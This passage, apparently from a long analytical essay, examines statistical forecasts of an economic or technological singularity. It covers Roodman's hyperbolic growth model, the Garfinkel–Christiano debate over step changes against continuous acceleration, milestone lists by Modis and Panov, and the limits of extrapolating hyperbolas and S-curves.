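| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, ancient output up to 63% lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, ancient output up to 2.7 times as high | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
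| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's figures, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Large errors in the ancient figures change the predicted date by only three or four years, as long as they all run in the same direction. Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 makes it 16 years later. A calculation made in 2000 would have put the explosion 31 years away, in 2031, and one made in 2019 would have put it 28 years away, in 2047. The date calculated from DeLong's figures has already passed.

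On the smooth curve, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate, so once B is settled, the current growth rate determines the date. Different values of B explain part of the gap between Roodman's 2047 and Nielsen's 1972, though both rely on Maddison's data. In 1955, with growth near 6 per cent, a B of 1 left 17 years, and a B of 0.55 would have left 31. The rest of the gap comes from the slower growth after 1955, which Roodman includes in his fit and Nielsen leaves out.

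Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make the explosion merely possible, but he found a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that it never comes. In his model, an economy below a certain size tends to shrink because losses outweigh reinvestment, while a larger one tends to explode. With the data from one million BCE onward, the threshold is roughly $80 million a year for the whole world. The economy of one million BCE was smaller, at $50 million, and has a 98 per cent chance in the model of never taking off. Output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion, so random shocks are extremely unlikely to bring it back below the threshold.

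The figure of 1 in 10^69 assumes that the equation is right. Roodman says that his ranges include the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimates, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. Even a 1 per cent chance that growth follows some other law, without an explosion, would far outweigh 10^-69. The figure describes how the equation behaves at today's level of output, and it would be a mistake to use it as a probability for the real world.

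Roodman's test of the equation also provides direct evidence that it is incomplete. He refitted it for each date using only earlier data, then checked where the actual figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Under the model, the chance of three results in a row that high is one in a thousand. Since 1990 the figures have fallen at persistently low percentiles. Growth during the industrial takeoff was faster than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

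An explosion in 2047, the median forecast, implies growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and almost 9 per cent in 2026. World output actually grew by only 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to double it. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with little sign of acceleration. Roodman says he can't rule out that these two centuries of steady growth are a pause in a much longer acceleration, or that they are the start of a permanent slowdown.

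The results are very different for other series. When the model is fitted to population alone, the median explosion date is 2175. It fails for income per person, since the median simulated path explodes by 6600 BCE. Income barely moved for millennia and then rose sharply, and an equation with a single variable cannot reproduce both. Roodman acknowledges this and argues that output suits the equation better because people reinvest output in the things that produce more of it.

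### Why Roodman does not forecast an explosion in 2047

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important at high growth rates. He suggests three possible omissions. Innovations take time to spread, but in the equation each one affects the whole world instantly. People change how much they consume and invest as their circumstances change, but the model holds those habits fixed. Production also uses up energy and natural resources, which are finite.

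Delays alone would keep output from becoming infinite but still allow an enormous rise, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of such a rise. Depleting natural resources could instead lead to collapse. In a separate simulation without random shocks, he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes and that slowly replenishes itself. The economy took off about a thousand years earlier than it did without this addition, but then resources collapsed and output fell to almost nothing.

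From this he concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. It may shoot up, crash or do one after the other, and he thinks people who expect growth to settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less underestimate the chances of all these outcomes. The argument depends little on the exact year and doesn't require complete belief in the model. In a later exchange he wrote that giving the explosive model even a little weight beside a conventional forecast greatly raises the odds of extreme outcomes.

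The tendency to accelerate is better supported than the collapse, because it comes from a fit to historical data, whatever their quality. The collapse comes from a simulation whose depletion rate Roodman chose for illustration and hopes is unrealistic. The historical series includes no global collapse of output, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely one is. The fit does support the claim that past growth rates have changed a great deal, which makes the steadiness of the last few decades a weak guide to the next few centuries.

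### One paragraph for 9,600 years

A few months later, the researcher Ben Garfinkel published the most detailed criticism of these fits, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). It examines the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming up to the twentieth century. Garfinkel tried to trace the numbers to their origins, and as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. That period covers the first two rows of the population table above and more than half of the third.

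The next row is almost as uncertain. If the figure for the year 1 may be wrong by 75 per cent in either direction, growth over the following thousand years could have been anything from slightly negative to 0.18 per cent a year. The upper end is twice the rate of the next five centuries, so the data are too imprecise to show whether growth sped up or slowed between the two periods.

Garfinkel then took the numbers at face value and estimated B using only data from before the Industrial Revolution. The data up to 1700 gave a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth and excludes proportional growth. When he started from 10,000 BCE and kept adding later dates, B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight produced a B above zero for most of the period, but only if he included the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

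He leaves out the industrial period because both explanations fit it. If an economy stood still until 1700 and grew by a constant 2 per cent afterwards, a fit to the whole record would still give a B well above zero, because growth would be low when the economy was small and high when it was large, even though the growth rate had changed only once. A positive B over the full ten thousand years shows only that growth rose at some point, which nobody disputes. A law of continuous acceleration also requires growth to have been rising before the jump.

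Researchers can avoid this guesswork by counting radiocarbon-dated charcoal, human remains and other archaeological deposits, and treating a larger number from one period as a sign of a larger population. Garfinkel looked at such series for several regions. Most show a short, steep rise in population, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by a plateau or decline. During the millennia with these rises, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This fits a step change at the arrival of farming better than a gradual acceleration over the whole period.

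This evidence has several weaknesses. Garfinkel read the patterns off published graphs and summary figures and did no statistical analysis of his own. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for this purpose. Deposits decay, and a society that changes its way of life may leave more charcoal without having more people. He had also used genetic estimates, but a commenter pointed out that these measure the size of the breeding population from which later people descend, which can shrink while the total population grows. Garfinkel agreed that they are probably of little use for estimating the total.

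He finds almost nothing to suggest that growth had been accelerating for millennia before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well, though he does not claim to have shown that this is what happened. Above all, he thinks nobody knows how fast the world economy grew before modern times.

### Step change or continuous acceleration

In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but he drew a different conclusion. He argued that without them, people should go back to whichever explanation was more plausible to begin with, which he thinks is continuous acceleration with random variation.

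One reason is that Roodman's equation is simpler. It has four constants in all, whereas the main alternative, Hanson's three exponentials, needs a growth rate for each phase and a starting size or date for each. A model with more adjustable constants will fit almost any data better, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also objects that people take the three phases seriously only because tradition treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as sudden. He thinks Garfinkel cannot dismiss ancient population figures as guesswork and then rely on folklore that is no more reliable.

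His other main argument concerns the years after 1500, the only period with tolerable data. Growth rose over several centuries rather than jumping from a farming rate to an industrial one, and three exponentials fit this gradual rise very badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition can last a few hundred years and need not look like one exponential taking over from another. Even the data for this period have serious gaps. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. Early in the period, maize and potatoes from the Americas also reached Europe and Asia, where they allowed farmers to cultivate land that had been nearly useless to them. This unusual event alone may have caused much of the early rise in population, without any general law of acceleration.

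Christiano also made a calculation that avoids regressions. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. That is too much to reconcile with the data, even allowing for plausible errors, so early growth must have been slower on average. But a single jump in the growth rate is enough to explain this. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.004 per cent a year until 5000 BCE and by 0.07 per cent from then until the year 1. Fivefold growth over 1,700 years is 0.09 per cent a year. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore came with the arrival of farming, as both explanations predict.

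Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested only a special case, Kremer's hypothesis of proportional growth (B = 1). Any B above zero leads to a singularity, though lower values take longer to reach it. Rejecting proportional growth therefore does not settle whether economic history points towards a singularity. Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism and agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the period before 1700 leaves that question open because it includes both zero and positive values. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 does not resolve it either, since his data include the industrial takeoff.

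Roodman also asked his critics for an explicit model of the random errors. Without one, he argued, every curve fits, because any gap between curve and data can count as noise. Garfinkel conceded that he had never said precisely what result would have confirmed the hypothesis. Roodman objected most sharply that Hanson's phases have no theoretical basis. Taken literally, the sum of exponentials implies that industry already existed two million years ago, in a quantity too small to notice, and grew at its own fixed rate until it overtook everything else.

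Garfinkel's case for a step change rests more on the work of economic historians than on curve fitting. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China was about as advanced and had something like thirty times as many people. That would be surprising if a larger population were the main cause of faster growth. He cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade had made British wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that replaced workers with fuel. In modern times, South Korea's economy has for long periods grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's, so institutions can evidently slow or speed growth whatever the size of the population.

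Christiano answered that such explanations become less convincing as the list of causes grows. If seven different things held growth back, we need a further explanation for why all seven changed together, and if they changed at different times, the result would look continuous. He regards Britain's lead over China as random variation of the kind Roodman's model allows, where a delay of 500 years is normal. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that the model does little to explain the event that most needs explaining.

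Some recent work on productivity supports several steps rather than one. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, and so by a falling percentage. The yearly amount has increased only occasionally, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found that this pattern fits better than exponential growth, and that professional forecasts follow it too. Productivity is only one part of world output, which also depends on population, capital and how fast poor countries catch up. Still, this pattern is a poor match for a smooth hyperbola, because growth slows between jumps, and for a single break, because there are three jumps in three centuries. With enough jumps, stepwise growth begins to look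 like continuous acceleration.

By the end of the exchange, neither side denied that growth rose greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and neither defended the ancient figures as reliable. Both accepted that growth in recent decades had not accelerated as a hyperbola requires. Roodman, whose own model had made the output of 1820 look improbable, wrote that accelerations may well come in episodes and that he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

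A step change does not rule out another acceleration either. Garfinkel observed that if growth has jumped twice in human history, simple extrapolation gives better than even odds of at least one more jump, although he gives such reasoning limited weight and attaches no date to it. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's phases could also lead to a singularity. If the next phase doubles the economy in days, the one after it might follow within days and double it in seconds. Christiano said that the answer he drew from history had only ever been "maybe, maybe not". He thinks this is enough to discard the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and he looks to current technology to find out what will happen instead.

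## Lists of turning points in the history of life and technology

Nobody knows how much the world produced in 3000 BCE, but archaeologists can date early writing fairly well. Several authors have therefore looked for acceleration in the dates of major events, starting with the first stars or the origin of life and ending with the internet. If the gaps between these events shrink in a regular way, extrapolating the pattern may give a date at which the gaps reach zero.

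The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the best-known list in 2002. He gathered 302 events from 15 timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe (Modis, 2012, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). The events fell into clusters, and he used the peak of each to date one of 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and printed the other 27 in *The Singularity Is Near*. At about the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 "biospheric revolutions", beginning with the origin of life.

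| Modis and Kurzweil | Panov |
|---|---|
| Origin of life, 4 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago |
| First flowering plants, 139 million years ago | No entry |
| Asteroid impact and first primates, 54.6 million years ago | Mammals succeed the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago |
| Domestication of fire, 325,000 years ago | Fire and *Homo erectus*, 600,000 to 700,000 years ago |
| Agriculture, 11,000 years ago | Agriculture, 9,000 to 12,000 years ago |
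| Greek democracy and Buddha, 437 BCE | Empires, Socrates and Buddha, 800 to 500 BCE |
| Fall of Rome and invention of zero, 560 | Beginning of the Middle Ages, 400 to 630 |
| Renaissance and printing, 1461 | Printing and manufacture, 1450 to 1550 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | Steam and mechanised industry, 1830 to 1840 |
| Modern physics, radio and cars, 1900 | No entry |
| DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
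| Internet and human genome, 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, 1991 |

Panov turned the dates into a rate by dividing 1 by the number of years from each event to the next. Modis puts 314 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, so the rate at the Renaissance is 1/314, or about 0.003 events a year. The latest event has no rate yet, because nobody knows when the next one will come.

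The historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev fitted curves to both sets of rates and published them in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the results as

Modis and Kurzweil: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. Both curves are hyperbolas. They imply roughly one great event per millennium at 2,000 years before the singularity, one per century at 200 years before it, and one per decade at 20 years before it.

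### Why the line looks so straight

A hyperbola of this kind becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying by ten. The points from both lists lie almost exactly on such lines. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025), a later version of the analysis, reports that the curves account for 99.89 and 99.91 per cent of the variation. The best-fitting exponential curve for Modis's list accounts for only 28 per cent, although Kurzweil had called the trend exponential.

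Large errors are hard to see on the chart, however, because its vertical axis covers a range of more than a hundred million to one. Modis puts the first mammals 210 million years ago and the first flowering plants 71 million years later, but the gap should be about 102 million years to fit the curve. The error of 31 million years is barely visible.

A list of past events must also lie close to such a line. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, because the next event has already happened. So the rate is at least 1 divided by the event's distance from the present. It can be much higher only if another event follows very quickly, which is rare when a compiler spreads two dozen events over ten billion years. In Modis's list, every gap is between a third and nine tenths of the distance to the present, so all the rates lie between 1.1 and 3 divided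 by that distance. This band is less than half a step wide on a chart with eight steps.

Modis's method makes this pattern more likely. He sorted the 302 events into bins that get wider further back in time, and took one date from each cluster. He based the bins on the clusters instead of fixing the spacing in advance, but widening bins still tend to produce widening gaps between dates, as long as no bin is empty.

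The straightness of the line also makes the data seem to determine the date better than they do. With the numerator fixed at 2.054, each gap in Modis's list implies its own date for the singularity, which is the date of the event before the gap plus 2.054 times the length of the gap.

| Event | Gap to the next event | Implied singularity |
|---|---|---|
| First mammals | 71 million years | 64 million years ago |
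| First stone tools | 1.6 million years | 1.2 million years from now |
| Greek democracy | 997 years | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome | 901 years | 2411 |
| Renaissance | 314 years | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modern physics | 50 years | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor | 45 years | 2042 |

Only the last few gaps between turning points narrow the predicted date to the present era. The earlier gaps, which span billions of years, make the chart more impressive but add almost nothing to the forecast.

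Different ways of fitting the same lists produce different dates. Panov's calculation gave 2004. Bellina and colleagues refitted the curves and got 2058 ± 18 for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. Their method makes each curve pass exactly through the last gap, and they acknowledge that the result depends strongly on where the list ends. They also counted Modis's dates back from 2020, although he had counted from 2000. Correcting this moves the estimate for his list from 2058 to 2038.

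### Lists that end at the compiler's own time

People remember recent events better and divide them more finely. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, suggests that memory and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. For example, a 200-year period would get as many entries as the 100 years after it. If people remember one event for every doubling of the distance from the present, the rate is exactly 2 divided by that distance. The 2 is very close to Modis's 2.054, and this pattern would appear even if important events had always happened at a constant pace.

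Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. The intervals between its turning points keep halving towards a singularity around 2040. The bow and arrow comes 256 human lifetimes before that date, and writing comes 64 lifetimes before. He admitted that, because he was born in 1963 and was keen to witness the singularity, he might be finding patterns that suited his wishes and ignoring those that did not.

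The date when someone compiles a list of turning points can become the date of the singularity. For example, if one person in 2000 and another in 1800 each picked events whose distances from their own present kept halving, the first list would imply a singularity in 2000 and the second would imply one in 1800.

| Years before the present | Event chosen in 2000 | Event chosen in 1800 | Years to the next event |
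|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| 800 | 1200 | 1000 | 400 |
| 400 | 1600 | 1400 | 200 |
| 200 | 1800 | 1600 | 100 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1700 | 50 |
| 50 | 1950 | 1750 | 25 |
| 25 | 1975 | 1775 | None yet |
| Fitted rate | 2/(2000 − t) | 2/(1800 − t) | |

Both curves fit perfectly. One goes to infinity in 2000 and the other in 1800, simply because that is when the compilers were writing.

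If history itself were accelerating towards 2029, a list made in 1800 should already have pointed to that year. Nobody seems to have made such a list. Cutting Modis's list off at 1775 doesn't help much, because its last three gaps give predicted dates of 1611, 2411 and 2106. The closest thing to an old list is Henry Adams's essay of 1909, and the earlier of its two predicted dates was only twelve years ahead.

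Modis raised the problem himself in what he called an afterthought. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He concluded that fading memory "by itself would suffice" to explain the pattern.

### No rule for what counts

A compiler has to decide which events are important enough to include. Modis treats all his milestones as equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He must therefore assign a larger change to a milestone that is followed by a shorter gap. On this formula, DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy together brought more than 40 million times as much change as the origin of life. This figure follows from the assumption of equal importance, which he does not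 test.

Modis's sources were also uneven. By his own account, only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent, one consisted of his own guesses, and another came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The dates can also differ greatly between lists. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the domestication of fire at 700,000 years ago, more than twice its age in the earlier list. For this update he used 128 events, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. A chatbot trained on human writing is likely to reproduce people's bias towards recent events.

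Some mistakes do not affect the curve. One version of the older list puts agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago, while another swaps the two dates. Both versions give the same result because the method uses only the dates.

Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, the curves are hard to test against later events. Extended past 1995, the first curve predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts only one since 1995, the emergence of AI in 2023. By that count the curve is failing, but nothing in the method prevents someone from adding CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and mRNA vaccines in 2020, which would fit the first two predicted dates.

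Modis's own forecasts are a fairer test because he both made them and later judged the events. In his 2012 chapter, continued acceleration would have brought milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinitely many within about two years after that. The S-curve he preferred predicted the next one in 2033. AI arrived ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted, but the accelerating forecast did far worse, since it implied infinitely many milestones by now and Modis has counted one.

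### Agreement between separate lists

Defenders answer that people working separately have found the same pattern. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently arrived at a crucial turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev corrects this account, noting that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, did not calculate a singularity, that Kurzweil did not fit a hyperbola, and that Panov's calculation gave 2004.

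Korotayev argues more carefully that the lists are independent. He had strong doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, and began to take the lists seriously only when he found that nearly the same equation fitted both. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources and Panov in Moscow from mostly Russian ones. Neither knew of the other's list, and their original bibliographies shared no sources. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and the two sets have little in common.

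This is good evidence that neither copied the other, but two people who use different sources can still share a habit. In the constructed example, a third compiler in 2000 could pick events 1,200, 600, 300, 150 and 75 years before the present. This list would share no events with the other list of 2000 but would give exactly the same curve. Two compilers who worked within a few years of each other can be expected to get similar dates.

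The two real lists also agree best from about 500 BCE onwards, the part that determines the date of the singularity. In that period, Panov has a counterpart for every entry in Modis's list except the one for 1900. The lists differ widely over apes and stone tools, which have almost no influence on the date. Both men divided history into the ancient, medieval and modern periods familiar from school, followed by industry and computers, so their later entries are much less independent than their bibliographies suggest.

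According to Korotayev, Leonid Grinin's list has almost twice as many transitions since the beginning of agriculture as Panov's. The gaps between them shrink by a factor of about 1.6 each time, compared with about 2.7 in Panov's list, but the rates still follow a hyperbola. The pattern therefore holds in both lists, even though Grinin divides history more finely. This would be expected if history were really accelerating, but also if each compiler chose events that were closer together towards the present.

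### The pattern before there were people

The biological entries seem to avoid bias from human memory, because no humans were alive to remember events such as the Cambrian explosion. Most of the range in both lists comes before any human technology, and the points still lie on the line. Korotayev adds that he and the biologist Alexander Markov had already found hyperbolic growth in the diversity of marine life.

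Compilers can favour the recent past in biology too. Younger rocks generally preserve more fossils, and both lists follow the line that leads to humans. Modis includes the first hominids, the first orangutan and the split between humans and chimpanzees, but not the spread of grasses or the evolution of whales. A biologist tracing the ancestry of whales would choose other events. Counts of marine species or genera are better evidence because they follow a rule for what to include, but they measure diversity rather than the rate of turning points. They may support the idea that life can grow hyperbolically for a time, but they can't confirm that human history will reach a singularity in the 2020s.

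For the human part of the lists, Korotayev uses Kremer's argument that more people produce more inventions. He finds a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of events in Panov's list. But this correlation uses at most about a dozen points, and two series that both rise steeply towards the present will correlate strongly whatever the cause. The correlation also relies on Kremer's doubtful figures for ancient population.

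The mechanism is plausible, but if population drives the pace of change, that pace should have stopped following the hyperbola when population did. Korotayev accepts this and thinks the slowdown began in the early 1970s. He interprets the dates of 2027 and 2029 as signs of a turn towards slower change, and sees no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil predicts.

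## What a fitted growth curve can and cannot show

Korotayev and Kurzweil draw opposite conclusions from the same list of turning points. The fitted curve cannot settle their disagreement because every data point lies before the curve's end date. Curves fitted to population and output have the same problem. They can show that growth was faster in later centuries than in earlier ones, but any date, ceiling or infinity comes from extending the curve beyond the data, and the data constrain these much less than a close fit suggests.

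### Why the last few points fix the date

Suppose two hyperbolas both pass through the 1958 world population, but one goes to infinity in 2027 and the other in 2040. The table sets the 1958 population at 100.

| Year | Curve ending in 2027 | Curve ending in 2040 | Second curve relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 18% higher |
| 1500 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 16% higher |
| 1800 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 12% higher |
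| 1900 | 54.3 | 58.6 | 8% higher |
| 1958 | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 2000 | 256 | 205 | 20% lower |
| 2020 | 986 | 410 | 58% lower |

The population estimates used to fit the 1960 curve typically differed from it by about 7 per cent. If the second curve is lowered by 8 per cent, it stays within 9 per cent of the first from the year 1 to 1958. The two separate clearly only after that, when the forecast is already being tested.

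Von Foerster and colleagues could give a margin of only 5.5 years around 2027 because independent errors in 24 estimates partly cancel. But if the errors all run in the same direction, they shift the predicted date. If historians had underestimated every population before 1800 by about 15 per cent, the corrected figures would favour 2040 over 2027. The uncertainty about ancient populations is much larger than 15 per cent.

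The most recent points matter most for estimating the end date, because the time left on a simple hyperbola is a constant, K, divided by the current population. If K is known, a 7 per cent error in the population moves the end date by about 7 per cent of the time left, which is 5 years for an observation from 1958, 30 years for one from 1600 and more than 140 years for one from the year 1.

In a well-known remark in the 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, with their formula and the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30 and they themselves to within about 10. These margins are about a quarter of the time then remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about a seventh for Napoleon and von Foerster's group, so most of the gain in precision came from being closer to the date. They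 also pointed out that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That percentage is 69 years as a share of the time since Christ, but in those 69 years the curve has to rise from under three billion people to infinity.

In Bellina and colleagues' version of the remark, Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time, and Napoleon only 30 years after his. That would put Charlemagne's date around 1100 and Napoleon's around the 1830s, whereas the original remark describes margins of error around 2027. They use the story to argue that the predicted date depends on the last observation. They are right, but their own calculations are better evidence for this than the story.

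Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020 and got a singularity in 2084, with a margin of 0.6 years. This is 57 years later than the date predicted in 1960, a gap about ten times the older margin and almost a hundred times the newer one. The new margin is so small partly because their method makes the curve pass exactly through the 2020 population. The same curve gives 3.7 billion people for 1950, when there were about 2.5 billion. It also implies that the population should now be growing by about 120 million a year, which they describe as in line with the actual average of 75 million.

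This kind of margin of error measures how far the date would move if the curve were right and only the random scatter changed. It does not account for the possibility that the curve is wrong, which turned out to be the larger source of error in both population fits.

The current growth rate provides a quick check on a fitted singularity date. For world output, the same authors get 2048, close to Roodman's median of 2047. But on a curve of their form, the growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left until the singularity, so output should have been growing by about 7 per cent a year in 2018. It was actually growing by about 3 per cent. The authors calculate an implied rate of 3.6 per cent, which is much closer, but only because their solution of the growth equation leaves out a factor of 2.

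### Early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Many people who doubt that growth will go to infinity expect an S-curve, which is just as hard to extrapolate. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) write the growth rate as a constant multiplied by a braking factor, which falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity approaches its ceiling. The factor stays close to 1 at first, so early data contain little information about the ceiling.

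In one of their examples, the brake on growth has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 therefore coincide until the brake acts on the one with the lowest ceiling, and no measurements before that point, however many or precise, could distinguish them. A similar problem can arise in a real market, where enthusiasts usually buy a new technology first. If everyone else behaves differently, early sales do not indicate how many people will eventually buy it.

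Sandberg and colleagues also simulated five noisy readings of an S-curve, the last taken at about 27 per cent of the ceiling. Over 500 trials, their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 if they already knew the initial growth rate. Both averages are close to the true value of 1, but they had assumed from the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so someone who learned nothing from the readings would also have estimated 1.

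According to Sandberg and colleagues, people who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. A study published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. A little over a year later, there had been at least ten times that many cases. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak ever since. Sandberg's team therefore recommends treating an early estimate of a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that whatever slows growth acts strongly from the beginning.

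Modis argues that the singularity cannot happen because every natural process that seems exponential is the early part of an S-curve. By the time an S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15 per cent above it, and the two should no longer be confused. He therefore puts the ceiling at about seven times the level at which a trend stops looking exponential. He adds that growth cannot seriously affect society before it reaches roughly 7 to 10 per cent of its ceiling, which would leave room for at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a singularity.

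The first part of this argument supports the opposite conclusion. If a trend still looks exponential, it can have completed at most 13 per cent of its growth, so it can still grow at least sevenfold. It could equally well be at a millionth of its ceiling. The argument then depends on the claim that growth has no serious effect until it is well advanced. Modis supports this claim with American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population, but he had to estimate the ceilings himself. For chips, he required the curve to level off by the late 2020s.

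Modis's two fits to world population show how little such ceilings can mean. The fit to data from 1900 to 2009 gives an S-curve that levels off at around 10 billion people. The fit to data from the time of Christ to 2000 gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached by about 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way. The second ceiling is about 175 times the first, and the first is far outside the second's error range. Modis does not dismiss the higher figure, and cites Cesare Marchetti's calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people.

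Several of his other forecasts have a turning point close to the time of writing. He put the midpoint of American economic growth at about 2013 and the peak in the rate of historical turning points in the mid-1990s. He reports that an S-curve fits American output three times as well as an exponential, which is good evidence that growth has slowed but not that output will stop growing at twice its present level. For internet use, he predicted ceilings of 72 per cent in the United States and 33 per cent outside the United States and the European Union, followed by a lull of about a decade. More than nine in ten Americans are now online, as is well over half of the rest of the world.

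In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but repeats his argument that a new one then takes over and computing keeps getting cheaper. He calculates that the laws of physics still allow "trillions fold improvement". A trillionfold improvement is 40 doublings, whereas a fourteenfold one is fewer than four. Modis maintains that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Both therefore accept a ceiling, but their estimates of how much improvement remains possible differ by about eleven orders of magnitude.

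Past growth cannot settle that disagreement, and physics gives only an outer limit. Ord points out that progress in AI could stop well below it. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program, and the available training data may lack information needed for some skills. Vinge, in another reply to Modis, asks how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires. If the ceiling is above that level, growth can be S-shaped and the singularity can still happen.

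### Infinity and the length of a step

Some of the infinities come from treating time as continuous. Bellina and colleagues start from a theory in which inventions are combinations of existing things. With M things there are about 2^M possible combinations, and if a fixed share of them works, each addition makes further additions much faster. In continuous time, the number of inventions goes to infinity at a finite date. If the model advances in steps of fixed length, each step adds a finite number of inventions, so the total remains finite at every date.

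The hundred-year hyperbola from the first section shows how much this matters. On the smooth curve, growth responds immediately to every increase in size, whereas in the stepwise version below, the amount added each decade depends only on the size at the start of that decade.

| Years elapsed | Smooth hyperbola | Same growth rule in ten-year steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.3 |
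| 100 | No finite value | 6.1 |
| 120 | No finite value | 20 |
| 140 | No finite value | 398 |
| 160 | No finite value | 26 million |

With yearly steps, the stepwise version reaches about 30 in year 100 instead of becoming infinite, and shorter steps would follow the smooth curve for longer. Even with ten-year steps, the quantity explodes only a few decades later than the smooth curve does. Removing the infinity therefore does little to make a growth forecast less extreme.

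Ord shows that a stepwise model still reaches infinity in finite time if the steps shorten quickly enough, as the doubling times of the smooth hyperbola do. Something similar happens when Bellina and colleagues use a stepwise version of their model to date the next two great turning points after the internet. They get 2045 and 2065. Because the second date falls after about 2058, when their smooth curve goes to infinity, they conclude that a singularity has no meaning in the stepwise model. But each gap between their turning points is about a third shorter than the last. Gaps of 45, 30 and 20 years are followed by gaps of 13, 9 and 6, and infinitely many turning points would have occurred by about 2103, so the stepwise calculation only delays the singularity by 45 years. The singularity would disappear if the gaps had a minimum length, and whether they do depends on what causes the turning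 points.

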